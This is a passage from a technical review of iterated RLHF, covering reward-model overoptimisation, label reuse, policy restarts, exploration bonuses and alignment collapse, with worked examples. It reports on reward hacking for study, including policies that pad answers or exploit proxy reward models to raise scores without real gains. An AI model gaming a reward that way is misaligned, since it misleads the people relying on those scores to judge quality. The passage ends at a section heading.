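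Engagement also doesn't show that people are better off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers took the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had started from and made versions that were more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging but no more helpful, and were sadder when conversations with them ended. Four weeks of using the chatbots brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

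Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that people with few friends offline felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots on Character.AI.

The trial also gives a reason to doubt seven-day tests. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions that kept their distance, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind used to train AI overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. On their fitted trend, the difference would still be between 9 and 10 points after five sessions, so a test that stopped after a week would miss most of the decline.

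## Does the gap close over rounds when the true reward is known?

Meta's researchers could tell that an old reward model scored new replies badly, but they lacked the exact measure of quality that a simulation provides. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) extended the gold-reward simulation of Gao and colleagues from one round to four. The proxy reward model moved closer to the gold reward model over the rounds but never fully matched it.

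### Four rounds of simulated feedback

The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for methods that learn from feedback. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 410 million. The proxy had 70 million in one set of runs and 160 million in another. At the start of each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new proxy, always from the same base model, and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 other instructions. Most versions of the experiment used eight random seeds.

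The KL penalty barely restrained the policy. Its weight was 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 points of reward. In the first round, the gold score dropped sharply when the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero.

The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank over the rounds in the best version of the loop, which kept all labels from earlier rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. The policy also reached higher gold scores for the same divergence. These gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every version.

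Some levelling-off is expected because each round adds the same number of labels to a growing total. The second round doubles the total, while the fourth increases it by only a third. If the best gold gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues found for one-off labels, the extra labels alone would raise it by about 5% in the second round, 3% in the third and 2% in the fourth. That law describes labels on the starting policy's answers, so it cannot predict these results, but it suggests that each round would add less even if each new batch were as informative as the last.

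More rounds would not necessarily close the rest of the gap. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues connect the loop to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. They call a reward model stable if training a policy against it, then refitting it to that policy's answers, produces the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges to a stable model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. With a penalty weight of 0.0001, raising one answer's score by 0.001 would multiply the exactly optimal policy's odds of giving that answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it can still turn small errors in the scores into large changes in behaviour.

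### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Two reward models can give the same average score and still disagree. Suppose the gold model scores half the answers at 1 and half at −1, while the proxy scores nine-tenths of them at 0.33 and the rest at −3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the proxy never scores an answer above 0.33.

To detect such differences, Wolf and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of how far apart two distributions are. They first rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, does not change which policy is better. They then calculated

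MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 · average k(p, g)

Here p and p′ are the proxy's scores for two different answers, g and g′ are gold scores, and k measures how similar two scores are, from 1 for identical scores towards 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, scores are as similar between the models as within each model, and the result is zero. In the example, with k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the result is about 0.28.

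In each round, the MMD first fell as the policy's answers came to resemble the labelled ones, then rose again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. This happens because the newest labels cover the answers that the previous round's policy gave, and a policy that restarts from the original model moves towards those answers and eventually past them. It then writes answers with no close match in the labels, especially among those that the proxy scores highest. A few badly misjudged answers hardly change an average over 2,000 instructions, but they change the shape of the distribution, and further training makes them more common.

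A low MMD does not prove that two reward models agree, because it doesn't compare their scores for the same answer. If the gold model scored half the answers at 1 and half at −1, a proxy that reversed every score would still have an MMD of zero. There is a hint of this problem in the experiment, where proxies trained on only the latest labels had a consistently low MMD in the final round, but policies trained against them did worse than policies trained against proxies that used all the labels. It would have been useful to also measure pairwise accuracy on each round's new answers, since a gold model can label any number of test pairs without human help.

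### Should old labels stay in the training set?

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining the labels, restarting the policy from the original model each time. The first kept all the labels, so the proxy had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. The second used only the latest 1,000. The third took an equal share from every round to make a total of 1,000, so the fourth proxy was trained on about 250 comparisons per round.

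Keeping all the labels gave the highest gold scores, with the largest lead between about 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from them came second, slightly ahead of using only the latest labels. The order was already the same in the second round. Choosing the sample so that each instruction appeared exactly once made little difference.

All three methods need the same number of new labels per round, so discarding old labels saves computing time but not labelling, which is usually the larger expense with human raters. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a loop without human labels. A mixture of first-round and newer data trained a better policy than either alone, and using only the newer data slightly weakened the reward model. The paper suggests that the older data keeps the reward model from forgetting what it learned first.

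### Newer labels or more labels?

By the fourth round, a proxy trained on all the labels so far has four times as many as in the first, and Gao and colleagues had already shown that more labels help even when they all compare the starting policy's answers. The versions with 1,000 labels remove this difference. In the latest-only version, the proxy learned from 1,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers in the first round and 1,000 comparisons of the third-round policy's answers in the fourth. The policy started from the original model both times, so the main difference was which policy had written the labelled answers.

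That difference was enough to prevent the collapse. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero beyond 200 nats of divergence, while the scores of policies trained on the latest labels, or on an equal sample from every round, stayed positive even at high divergence. This is the study's best evidence that fresh labels help for reasons other than their number, though it is a little less certain than the other results because the latest-only version ran with four random seeds instead of eight.

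The extra lead from keeping everything probably comes mostly from having more labels, and Wolf and colleagues interpret it the same way. Settling this would have required a version with 4,000 labels that all described the original policy's answers. Without it, the experiment shows that newer labels can prevent the collapse, but a larger number of old labels might have prevented it too.

The amount of data may also have mattered more here than it would in a real project. A set of 1,000 labels is very small for a reward model, and below the minimum of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found in a different set-up. Keeping all the labels also did better at divergences closer to those of real training. Anthropic's runs typically stayed below 100 nats, well short of where the first-round policy collapsed. Divergences from different models are not strictly comparable, but a team that stops training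 early might gain more from the larger dataset than from protection against a later collapse.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* tests whether more comparisons help when all of them are between answers from starting policies. The researchers trained policies of 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps against a proxy fitted to 3,000 comparisons, then replaced the proxy with one fitted to 20,000 or 80,000 and continued training. All three replacements narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores and raised the gold score, and the model with 80,000 comparisons narrowed the gap most. The added comparisons therefore helped even after the policy had changed. But the replacements used roughly seven to 27 times as many comparisons, and with all three the policies kept adding length and formatting.

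In theory, there is also a limit to how much old labels can help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. The best such model for the original policy's answers is generally not the best one for a later policy's answers, however many labels it is trained on. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve misses the next stretch, even with unlimited data from the first. A reward model that could represent human preferences exactly would not have this problem.

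### Combining reward models instead of labels

A team can also reuse earlier rounds by keeping the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues compared the latest model with three ways of combining the models from every round. The first averages the models' scores. The second, which they call worst-case optimisation, takes the lowest score. The third averages the models' parameters to make a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one of the originals.

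The padded-answer example shows why these methods can behave differently. On a scale where a good answer scores zero, the first reward model scored padded answers at 1 and curt ones at −1. The second, after a refit that overcorrected, scored padded answers at −1.39 and curt ones at 1. Averaging gives −0.2 and 0, so padded answers score only slightly below good ones and curt answers score the same as good ones. Taking the lower score gives −1.39 and −1, close to the true values of −1.39 and −0.85. Taking the lower score works here because the two models overrate different kinds of answer. It would do harm if an old model had underrated a kind of good answer. It also requires a common scale, because a model that gave lower scores to everything would always determine the result.

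In the experiments with the 70-million-parameter proxy, none of the combinations did as well as keeping all the labels. Averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the latest model, and averaging the parameters differed noticeably only at medium divergences. Coste and colleagues built ensembles for a single round, whereas each model here learned from a different round's answers. An old model in such a combination has to score answers unlike any it learned from, and its errors count as much as the newest model's scores.

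With the 160-million-parameter proxy, gold scores were higher throughout, and score averaging and worst-case optimisation gained the most. By the fourth round, these two methods nearly matched the gold scores from keeping all the labels. However, both must run every old model on every answer, so training gets slower with each round.

### Where each round's policy should start

Anthropic's team restarted the policy each round. Continuing from the last policy instead avoids repeating earlier training, but any bad behaviour it has learned carries over. Wolf and colleagues compared these two approaches with a compromise that starts from a weighted average of the parameters of the previous round's starting and final policies.

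Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted improved every round with labels sampled in the same way, so the difference came from the starting point. The compromise also improved steadily, but it did not catch up with restarting in four rounds and could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

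Correcting the reward model does not by itself bring back good answers that the policy has almost stopped producing, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the policy produces. If training has reduced the probability of a good answer to one in a million, a run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. Wolf and colleagues observed that long training made the continuing policies' answers less varied. Less variety also makes the next round's labels less useful.

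Restarting restores the variety, and the old labels stop the new policy from repeating past mistakes. Suppose the second-round policy learned to write padded answers, and the gold model gave them low scores. A restarted policy writes few padded answers at first, and the proxy, trained on those labels, scores them low if they become more common. If the team had deleted the labels, the restarted policy might have learned the same habit again. However, every round must also repeat the useful training, which limits how far the policy can improve in a fixed number of steps.

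Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved that good answers can almost disappear during training even when the reward is exactly right. In their example, the starting policy gives a best answer at least one time in six. Standard policy-gradient training raises the average reward but makes the best answers exponentially rare, and progress stalls for an exponentially long time. A KL penalty on distance from the original policy does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is too weak to keep the best answers from becoming rare during training.

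Instead of restarting, Huang and colleagues recommend a strong penalty on distance from the most recent policy, with frequent updates to that reference point. This works when the reward is fixed and correct, because every gain is real and worth keeping. Restarting makes more sense in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, where part of what the policy had learned was how to exploit the proxy.

Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the last policy, and their method did better than ordinary training. Between stages of training, they move the KL reference to the current policy and refit the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy is likely to write. They collect no new labels. In a gold-reward simulation with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, summaries from ordinary training beat the reference summaries 65% of the time, compared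 with 80% after three stages of their method.

Most of that gain may come from moving the reference rather than reweighting the labels. The researchers flattened the weights so strongly that an answer 72 billion times as likely under the new policy would count only about 1.03 times as much. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter policy and one random seed, moving the reference without refitting the reward model gave an improvement of about 8 percentage points, compared with 12 for the full method.

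Continuing probably succeeded here and failed for Wolf and colleagues because the penalty here was stronger. Ackermann and colleagues used a weight of 0.05, 500 times as large, although the reward scales differ, so their policies were less likely to have gone badly wrong before the next stage began. The policies that received better proxies in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* also improved without a restart. In the four-round experiment, the compromise starting point also did much better with the larger proxy, perhaps because larger proxies did less harm to the policy in the early rounds. A restart thus seems most valuable after overoptimisation has done serious damage.

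### Evidence from larger models

Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on a single graphics processor to run one random seed of one version, plus 18 hours of scoring with the gold model, which helps explain why they used a small policy. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes over a single round, so a more capable policy might still find new exploits after each correction.

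Larger policies trained against a fixed proxy do not always collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built the test bed for the reward-model replacements described above, using policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a KL penalty weight of 0.005. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, which levelled off instead of falling sharply. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. If they are right, the first-round collapse in the four-round experiment was partly due to its very weak penalty, and repeated feedback would have less damage to prevent in ordinary training. It could still help, since about half of the apparent improvement was not real.

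Collapse can happen at larger sizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, its Elo rating from that judge rose by about 160 points, while its rating from a separate gold judge fell by about 300. On the usual Elo scale, a 300-point drop means the later policy would win about 15% of comparisons with the earlier one.

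*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports the closest larger-scale test of repeated feedback. The test ran five rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping all the data and restarting from the original model each time. An unwanted bias grew quickly in the early rounds, and by the fifth round the loop had curbed it only with some loss of answer quality. This fits the finding that repeated feedback corrects faults gradually and incompletely. But the test used only one training procedure, so it doesn't show whether keeping all the data and restarting are still the best choices at that size.

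### What gold labels leave out

The gold model always labels the same pair the same way, however close the two answers are. Human raters make mistakes and disagree, which makes each label less informative. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, it would take roughly four times as many to estimate a preference equally well. A loop with 1,000 human labels per round would therefore probably improve more slowly than the simulated one.

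The gold model is also fixed, which favours keeping old labels, because a gold label from the first round is still correct in the fourth. Human labels can go out of date when a team rewrites its guidelines, as Meta's did after version 12 of its chatbot, or when raters get used to better answers. The old labels may then contradict the new ones, and a reward model that treats them equally will learn a mixture of two standards. The simulation does not show how much standards would have to change before it was better to discard the older data.

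According to Coste and colleagues, researchers make the gold model much larger than the proxy to mimic how human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. Here the gold model was 100 times as large as the smaller proxy. This reproduces one difficulty of learning from people, but not the risk that the policy learns to get high ratings for bad outputs, because the gold model's scores define which outputs are good.

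The result therefore depends on which gold model the researchers choose. Wang and colleagues used two gold models that agreed with each other on 91% of 444 test pairs, so a proxy that matched one perfectly would still disagree with the other on about 9%. Two judges from an unrelated family of models agreed with the combined gold score on 85% and 86% of the pairs.

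## How often should feedback be renewed, and on which answers?

Wolf and colleagues divided their simulated labels into four equal rounds. A team with a fixed labelling budget could instead use one round or several hundred, and it can also choose which pairs of answers the raters see. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both choices on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026).

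### Four ways to use the same labels

The researchers had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. They collected one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability of choosing each one, and picked at random according to those probabilities. It therefore sometimes chose the answer it scored lower, which the gold models in earlier simulations never did.

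Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

- One-off labels (offline): the starting policy writes all the answers, and the researchers fit one reward model and train one policy.
- Periodic refits: after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, the researchers fit a new reward model to all the labels so far and train a new policy from the starting model. That policy writes the next answers.
- Updates after every batch: 64 new labels slightly adjust the existing reward model, which then slightly adjusts the existing policy. Nothing restarts.
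- Information-directed exploration: this also updates after every batch, but the rater sees the pair of answers on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.

To find that pair, the policy generates 16 answers to a prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks, all attached to the same reward model, each predict how likely the rater is to choose one answer over the other. The rater then compares the two answers in the pair with the most varied predictions. Each small network is the sum of a fixed random part and a trained part, so their predictions tend to differ where the existing labels do not yet determine which answer the rater would prefer. Together, the networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

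One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich vegetables was positive or negative. The ensemble disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most about "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the second pair helps the reward model learn which sentiment is correct.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that one-off labelling reached with 200,000. Periodic refits and ordinary updates after every batch also did much better than one-off labelling. However, the periodic procedure is the same as one-off labelling for the first 20,000 labels, because it is still in its first period.

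The paper also gives a figure of 1,000-fold, but this is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each procedure, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. Extended to a million labels, the curves predict that exploration would match one-off labelling with a billion. That is 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment. The prediction also depends heavily on b. A saving that grows from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for one-off labelling. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

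### The collapse under constant updates

Earlier methods that updated after every batch improved for a while and then collapsed. A team could go back to a policy saved before the collapse, or delay it with a lower learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies cost performance. Their own remedy was a small change to the training signal. When the reward model compares answer Y with answer Y′, the policy update changes the log-probability of Y in proportion to

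P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives Y a 73% chance. Without ε, the signal is +0.23 for Y and −0.23 for Y′. With ε at 0.01, the signals become +0.24 and −0.22, so the update encourages the better answer slightly more than it discourages the worse one. This prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

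Asghari and colleagues do not explain why such a small term matters so much. It may matter because making an answer less likely moves probability to everything else the policy could write, including nonsense that no rater has seen. They sampled answers using only the five most likely tokens at each step, so a slight push towards every sampled answer would keep probability on plausible text. The KL penalty offers less protection here than in most RLHF, because it measures distance from a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters, which can drift with the policy. It is also unclear whether the collapse was overoptimisation or unstable training, since the paper reports win rates but not the accuracy of the successive reward models.

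### Reasons for caution about the tenfold saving

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of updating more often. The procedures that updated after every batch also had the affirmative nudge, and they trained on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest among 16. After each labelled batch, they trained on 64 more prompts that needed no labels. The periodic procedure had none of these, so its lower win rate may have several causes. The effect of choosing pairs is easier to isolate, because exploration otherwise worked much like ordinary updating after every batch. Exploration's reward model had a more complex final layer, but the same layer did not improve the other procedures.

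The same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so the win rates measure how quickly each procedure learned the preferences of one fixed model. If that model overrated long answers, a more efficient procedure would need fewer labels to learn to pad its answers. One published example does show a real improvement, though a single chosen example is weak evidence. On a question about walking speed, the exploration policy found the right distance, 50 km, while the one-off policy answered 33.33 km. Asghari and colleagues also state that they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

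### The cost of 20,000 labels in one, four or twenty rounds

Asghari and colleagues write that shorter periods improve the periodic procedure but require more training. The table shows this trade-off for a budget of 20,000 labels, assuming each round refits the reward model to all labels so far and restarts the policy.

| Rounds | Labels per round | Policy training runs | Comparisons processed in all refits | Labels on answers from already trained policies |
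|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 0% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 4 | 50,000 | 75% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 210,000 | 95% |

Going from one round to four moves three-quarters of the labels to answers from policies that have already trained on feedback. Twenty rounds would raise that share by only another 20 percentage points and take five times as many policy runs as four. At the pace of Anthropic's project, about one round a week, twenty rounds would also take nearly five months.

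Small rounds also have a statistical disadvantage. The first of twenty reward models would have only 1,000 labels, half the minimum that Gao and colleagues found, and the policy trained against it might be a poor source of answers for the second round. Rare faults are also harder to measure. If 1% of answers have a fault, it appears in about 100 of 5,000 pairs but only 20 of 1,000. If raters choose the faulty answer in a fifth of the pairs where it appears, the uncertainty in that rate is about 18 percentage points either way with 20 pairs, compared with 8 points with 100. Later rounds add examples, but until then the policy trains on a rough estimate.

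A few large rounds therefore seem a sensible default when every round means a restart, though none of these experiments compares one, four and twenty rounds on the same budget. If a team updates the existing models instead, the whole project becomes one long policy run, and the best number of rounds may differ. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, calculated how much computing time updating saves when the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features. Refitting to all the comparisons after each new one takes time that grows as T² log T for T comparisons, so doubling the number of labels more than quadruples the time. Their method processes each comparison once and then discards it, so doubling the number of labels only doubles the time.

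With human raters, frequent updates involve delays that the simulator did not have. A budget of 20,000 labels makes about 312 batches of 64. If raters took half an hour over each batch, roughly the deadline in the GPT-2 experiments, policy training would pause for a total of six and a half days.

Refitting the reward model more often doesn't always help. Ackermann and colleagues refitted theirs to old labels after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 training samples, and the longest interval worked best. They suspect the cause was the value function, an auxiliary network that predicts the reward and steadies training. They reset it at each refit, and it was inaccurate for some time afterwards. The refits also used no new labels, so there was less to gain from doing them often.

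### When two answers from the current policy teach little

Frequent labelling cannot teach the reward model about answers that the policy never writes. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved this for a case with only two possible answers, where the starting policy rarely gives the better one. They analysed online DPO, which samples both answers from the current policy, adds the label to the data and updates the policy directly. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, they showed that for some starting policies the loop can remain at least an eighth of a point below the best achievable result for

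½ · exp(1/(8β))

comparisons. With β at 0.01, that is about 134,000 comparisons, but with β at 0.02 it is only about 260. The problem is therefore severe only when the penalty is very weak, which is also when the policy has the most freedom to move towards better answers.

Comparisons can also be uninformative when the loop is designed to explore. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers, where A is worth 1 point and B and C are worth nothing. An existing exploration method makes B and C more likely because it is uncertain how they compare with A. It then draws both answers in each pair from the resulting policy, so the rater keeps comparing B with C, and nobody can learn from these labels that A is better. Li and Yan proved that this has at least a 16% chance of continuing for a number of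 comparisons that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

### Adding a bonus for exploration

The method that Xie and colleagues propose, XPO, changes both the sampling and the training objective. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the starting policy. After each comparison, the new policy is the one that minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ( β · log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) )

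Here y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ is the other one, π₀ is the starting policy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, which treats β times the log-ratio as the answer's reward and fits these implied rewards to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. The first sum is the exploration bonus, weighted by α and taken over answers ỹ sampled from the starting policy. Minimising it makes those answers less likely and moves probability to others. This improves the policy if the other answers are good, and if they are bad, we will learn that from the next labels.

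In the main theorem, the gap between the best policy in the sequence and the optimum shrinks roughly as √(C/T), where T is the number of comparisons. The constant C measures how well an ideal fixed mixture of answers could cover every policy under consideration. In earlier guarantees, the corresponding constant depended on how well the starting policy covered those policies, and it could be exponentially larger. In the two-answer case, C is at most 2, no matter how rarely the starting policy gives the better answer.

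The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that one of the policies under consideration is exactly optimal. It also assumes that training finds the true minimum of the objective. This is hard because the bonus makes the objective non-convex, so training can get stuck at a worse solution. The bound contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies this factor by about 55 and the number of labels needed by about 3,000.

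Xie and colleagues used XPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters over three rounds, with labels from another model. The trained model scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same training without XPO's exploration bonus. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 27.2 with the bonus and 24.9 without it. They caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so these gains could be due to chance.

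Li and Yan also found a weakness in XPO's sampling. If the starting policy nearly always gives a very poor answer, the current policy's answer wins almost every comparison, and the labels don't show which of two much better answers is better. They proved only a small shortfall, 0.01 points with a probability of at least 1 in 64, so the example shows that the method can fail without showing that it often does. They recommend comparing the current policy's answer with one from the previous policy. Anthropic's team had compared answers from different versions of its policy for variety, and this analysis gives another reason to do so. Li and Yan's guarantee covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts, and they ran no experiments.

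Li, Oh and Li (2025) proved in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that one common formulation of this family of bonuses, taken literally with the usual KL penalty, has no effect on the resulting policy. Working versions such as XPO avoid the problem through approximations. In a three-round test with a reward model as rater, XPO's win rate was 1.3 points above ordinary DPO with one base model and 0.7 points below it with another. Three versions of their own bonus gained 1.2 to 2.6 points.

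Their bonus helped more when the training problems were hard. They trained a model on mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts, then tested it on three mathematics benchmarks. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained by ordinary DPO solved 57% on average, compared with 62% to 63% for the versions with the bonus. A program checked the answers, so this improvement does not depend on a reward model's scores. The result also fits the theory that exploration matters most when the starting policy rarely produces good answers.

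### Giving old comparisons new weights

A team that cannot afford new labels may still be able to make better use of its old ones. Ackermann and colleagues do this by reweighting them towards the current policy. In principle, the weight of a comparison is

w = ( π(y⁺) · π(y⁻) ) / ( π₀(y⁺) · π₀(y⁻) )

In the padded-answer example, the first period of training raised the share of padded answers from 10% to 46% and lowered that of good ones from 85% to about 54%. An old comparison between a good answer and a padded one therefore gets a weight of (0.54/0.85) × (0.46/0.10), or about 2.9. About 34 of every 200 old pairs are of this kind, and after reweighting they count as much as 99, close to the number in a fresh sample of 200. This gives the comparison the right emphasis in training, but there are still only 34 labels for it, so the uncertainty is about 14 percentage points instead of the 8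 from a fresh sample. Reweighting also can't reveal a new fault in the policy that appears in none of the old pairs.

Large weights also make the fit less reliable. Ackermann and colleagues derive an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes about a hundred times as many labels. They therefore flattened the weights heavily in practice by raising them to the power 0.001. Stronger weighting brought no clear benefit. In one test, powers of 0.001 and 0.01 both gave a win rate of 74.3%, and 0.03 gave 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

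Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy, their full method raised the average win rate on summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, but the gains on chatbot prompts were only about 3 points. Their main experiments include no run with fresh labels, so they don't show how much of the benefit of relabelling the method recovers. The nearest comparison, an existing method that samples new answers from the policy but labels them automatically, averaged 57.1%, with a spread of almost 10 points between runs. New answers without new judgements therefore gave no clear advantage over ordinary training.

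*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another way to reduce the need for new labels. The method takes a reward model trained on old comparisons and continually adapts it to the current policy's answers. In a simulation with a known true reward, this made training faster and gave better results on a separate test set. As with reweighting, the only human judgements are the original ones, so the method cannot detect when people dislike something new.

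### Correcting a reward instead of replacing it

A team can also collect new labels but use them only to correct the reward it already has. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a reward function written by hand and learns a correction g:

repaired reward = original reward + g

Each round compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, adds the new preferences to the old ones and refits g, the correction to the original reward. If the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, the training loss penalises any correction to the reward of either behaviour. The loss penalises raising the reward of the preferred behaviour if the original ranking is wrong, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the behaviour that was overrated. These penalties are reduced over the rounds in case the original reward has other kinds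 of error.

In the padded-answer example, this would favour lowering the scores of padded answers. It would also make the refit less likely to overcorrect by raising the scores of all short answers, because the old reward model had correctly ranked good answers above curt ones. That protection requires the data to include comparisons between good and curt answers.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated control tasks: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world. With the same number of new preferences, it matched or beat learning a reward from scratch on every task. After only two updates it was well ahead on every task except traffic, where the two were level. Replacing the special penalties with the ordinary preference loss made results worse and less stable. Two competing methods chose pairs by the reward model's uncertainty, much as Asghari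 and colleagues did. Comparing the policy with a fixed reference worked better on most of these tasks, so uncertainty is not always the best way to choose pairs.

Repairing a reward therefore takes fewer fresh labels, but it still takes some in every round. The reduction also depends on the original reward being wrong in only a few ways. In each of these tasks, the original reward had a specific known fault, such as leaving out the political consequences of a lockdown, and the labels came from a simulated judge who knew the true reward. A reward model for language may have many small errors spread across different kinds of answer, and correcting them could take as many labels as learning a new reward.

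## Can retraining on the policy's own answers make the reward model worse?

The reward model learns only from answers that some policy wrote, so the policy partly determines the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that ordinary training does not account for this influence, so repeated rounds can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of removing them. They call this failure alignment collapse.

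### The missing part of the gradient

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its parameters raises the penalised score fastest. Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's, and J(θ, φ) for the policy's average score minus the KL penalty. If the team refits the reward model as closely as possible to labels on the current policy's answers, the new parameters depend on the policy. Call them φ*(θ). After the refit the policy's penalised score is J(θ, φ*(θ)), and its gradient has two parts:

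total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first part, ∂J/∂θ, is the usual policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The second part is the product of dφ*/dθ, which is how much the refitted parameters move when the policy changes, and ∂J/∂φ, which is how much the average score moves when those parameters change. Gauthier and colleagues call this product the parameter-steering term, and standard RLHF leaves it out.

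The same result can be written for a single answer:

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the current score of answer y to prompt x. The influence I(x, y) is the rate at which the refitted parameters would shift if this answer counted slightly more in the training data, and g is the average effect of each parameter on the scores of the policy's answers.

### A reward model that measures only length

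Suppose a reward model gives each answer a score of w times its length. A good answer has length 1 and a true value of 1, while a padded one has length 2 and a true value of 0. The policy writes 90% good answers and 10% padded ones. As in the paper's simplified setting, refitting on these answers minimises the squared difference between scores and true values, which gives w = 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69.

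| Answer | True value | Score | Steering correction | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.69 | +0.26 | 0.95 |
| Padded | 0 | 1.38 | −2.34 | −0.96 |

Each extra padded answer, once labelled, lowers w and the score of everything the policy writes. Padding is worse by 1.9 points when this effect is included, although it is better on the scores alone.

The standard loop uses only the scores, so the share of padded answers rises. The refit lowers w to 0.2 if that share reaches 50%, and to 0.03 if it reaches 90%. At every stage, a padded answer still gets twice the score of a good one. The labels are correct throughout, but the reward model cannot represent what they show.

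Ordinary RLHF would avoid this problem because it uses comparisons. If raters chose the padded answer over the good one 20% of the time, fitting the same one-parameter model to their choices would give w = −1.39 and rank the good answer higher.

### The ten-dimensional simulation

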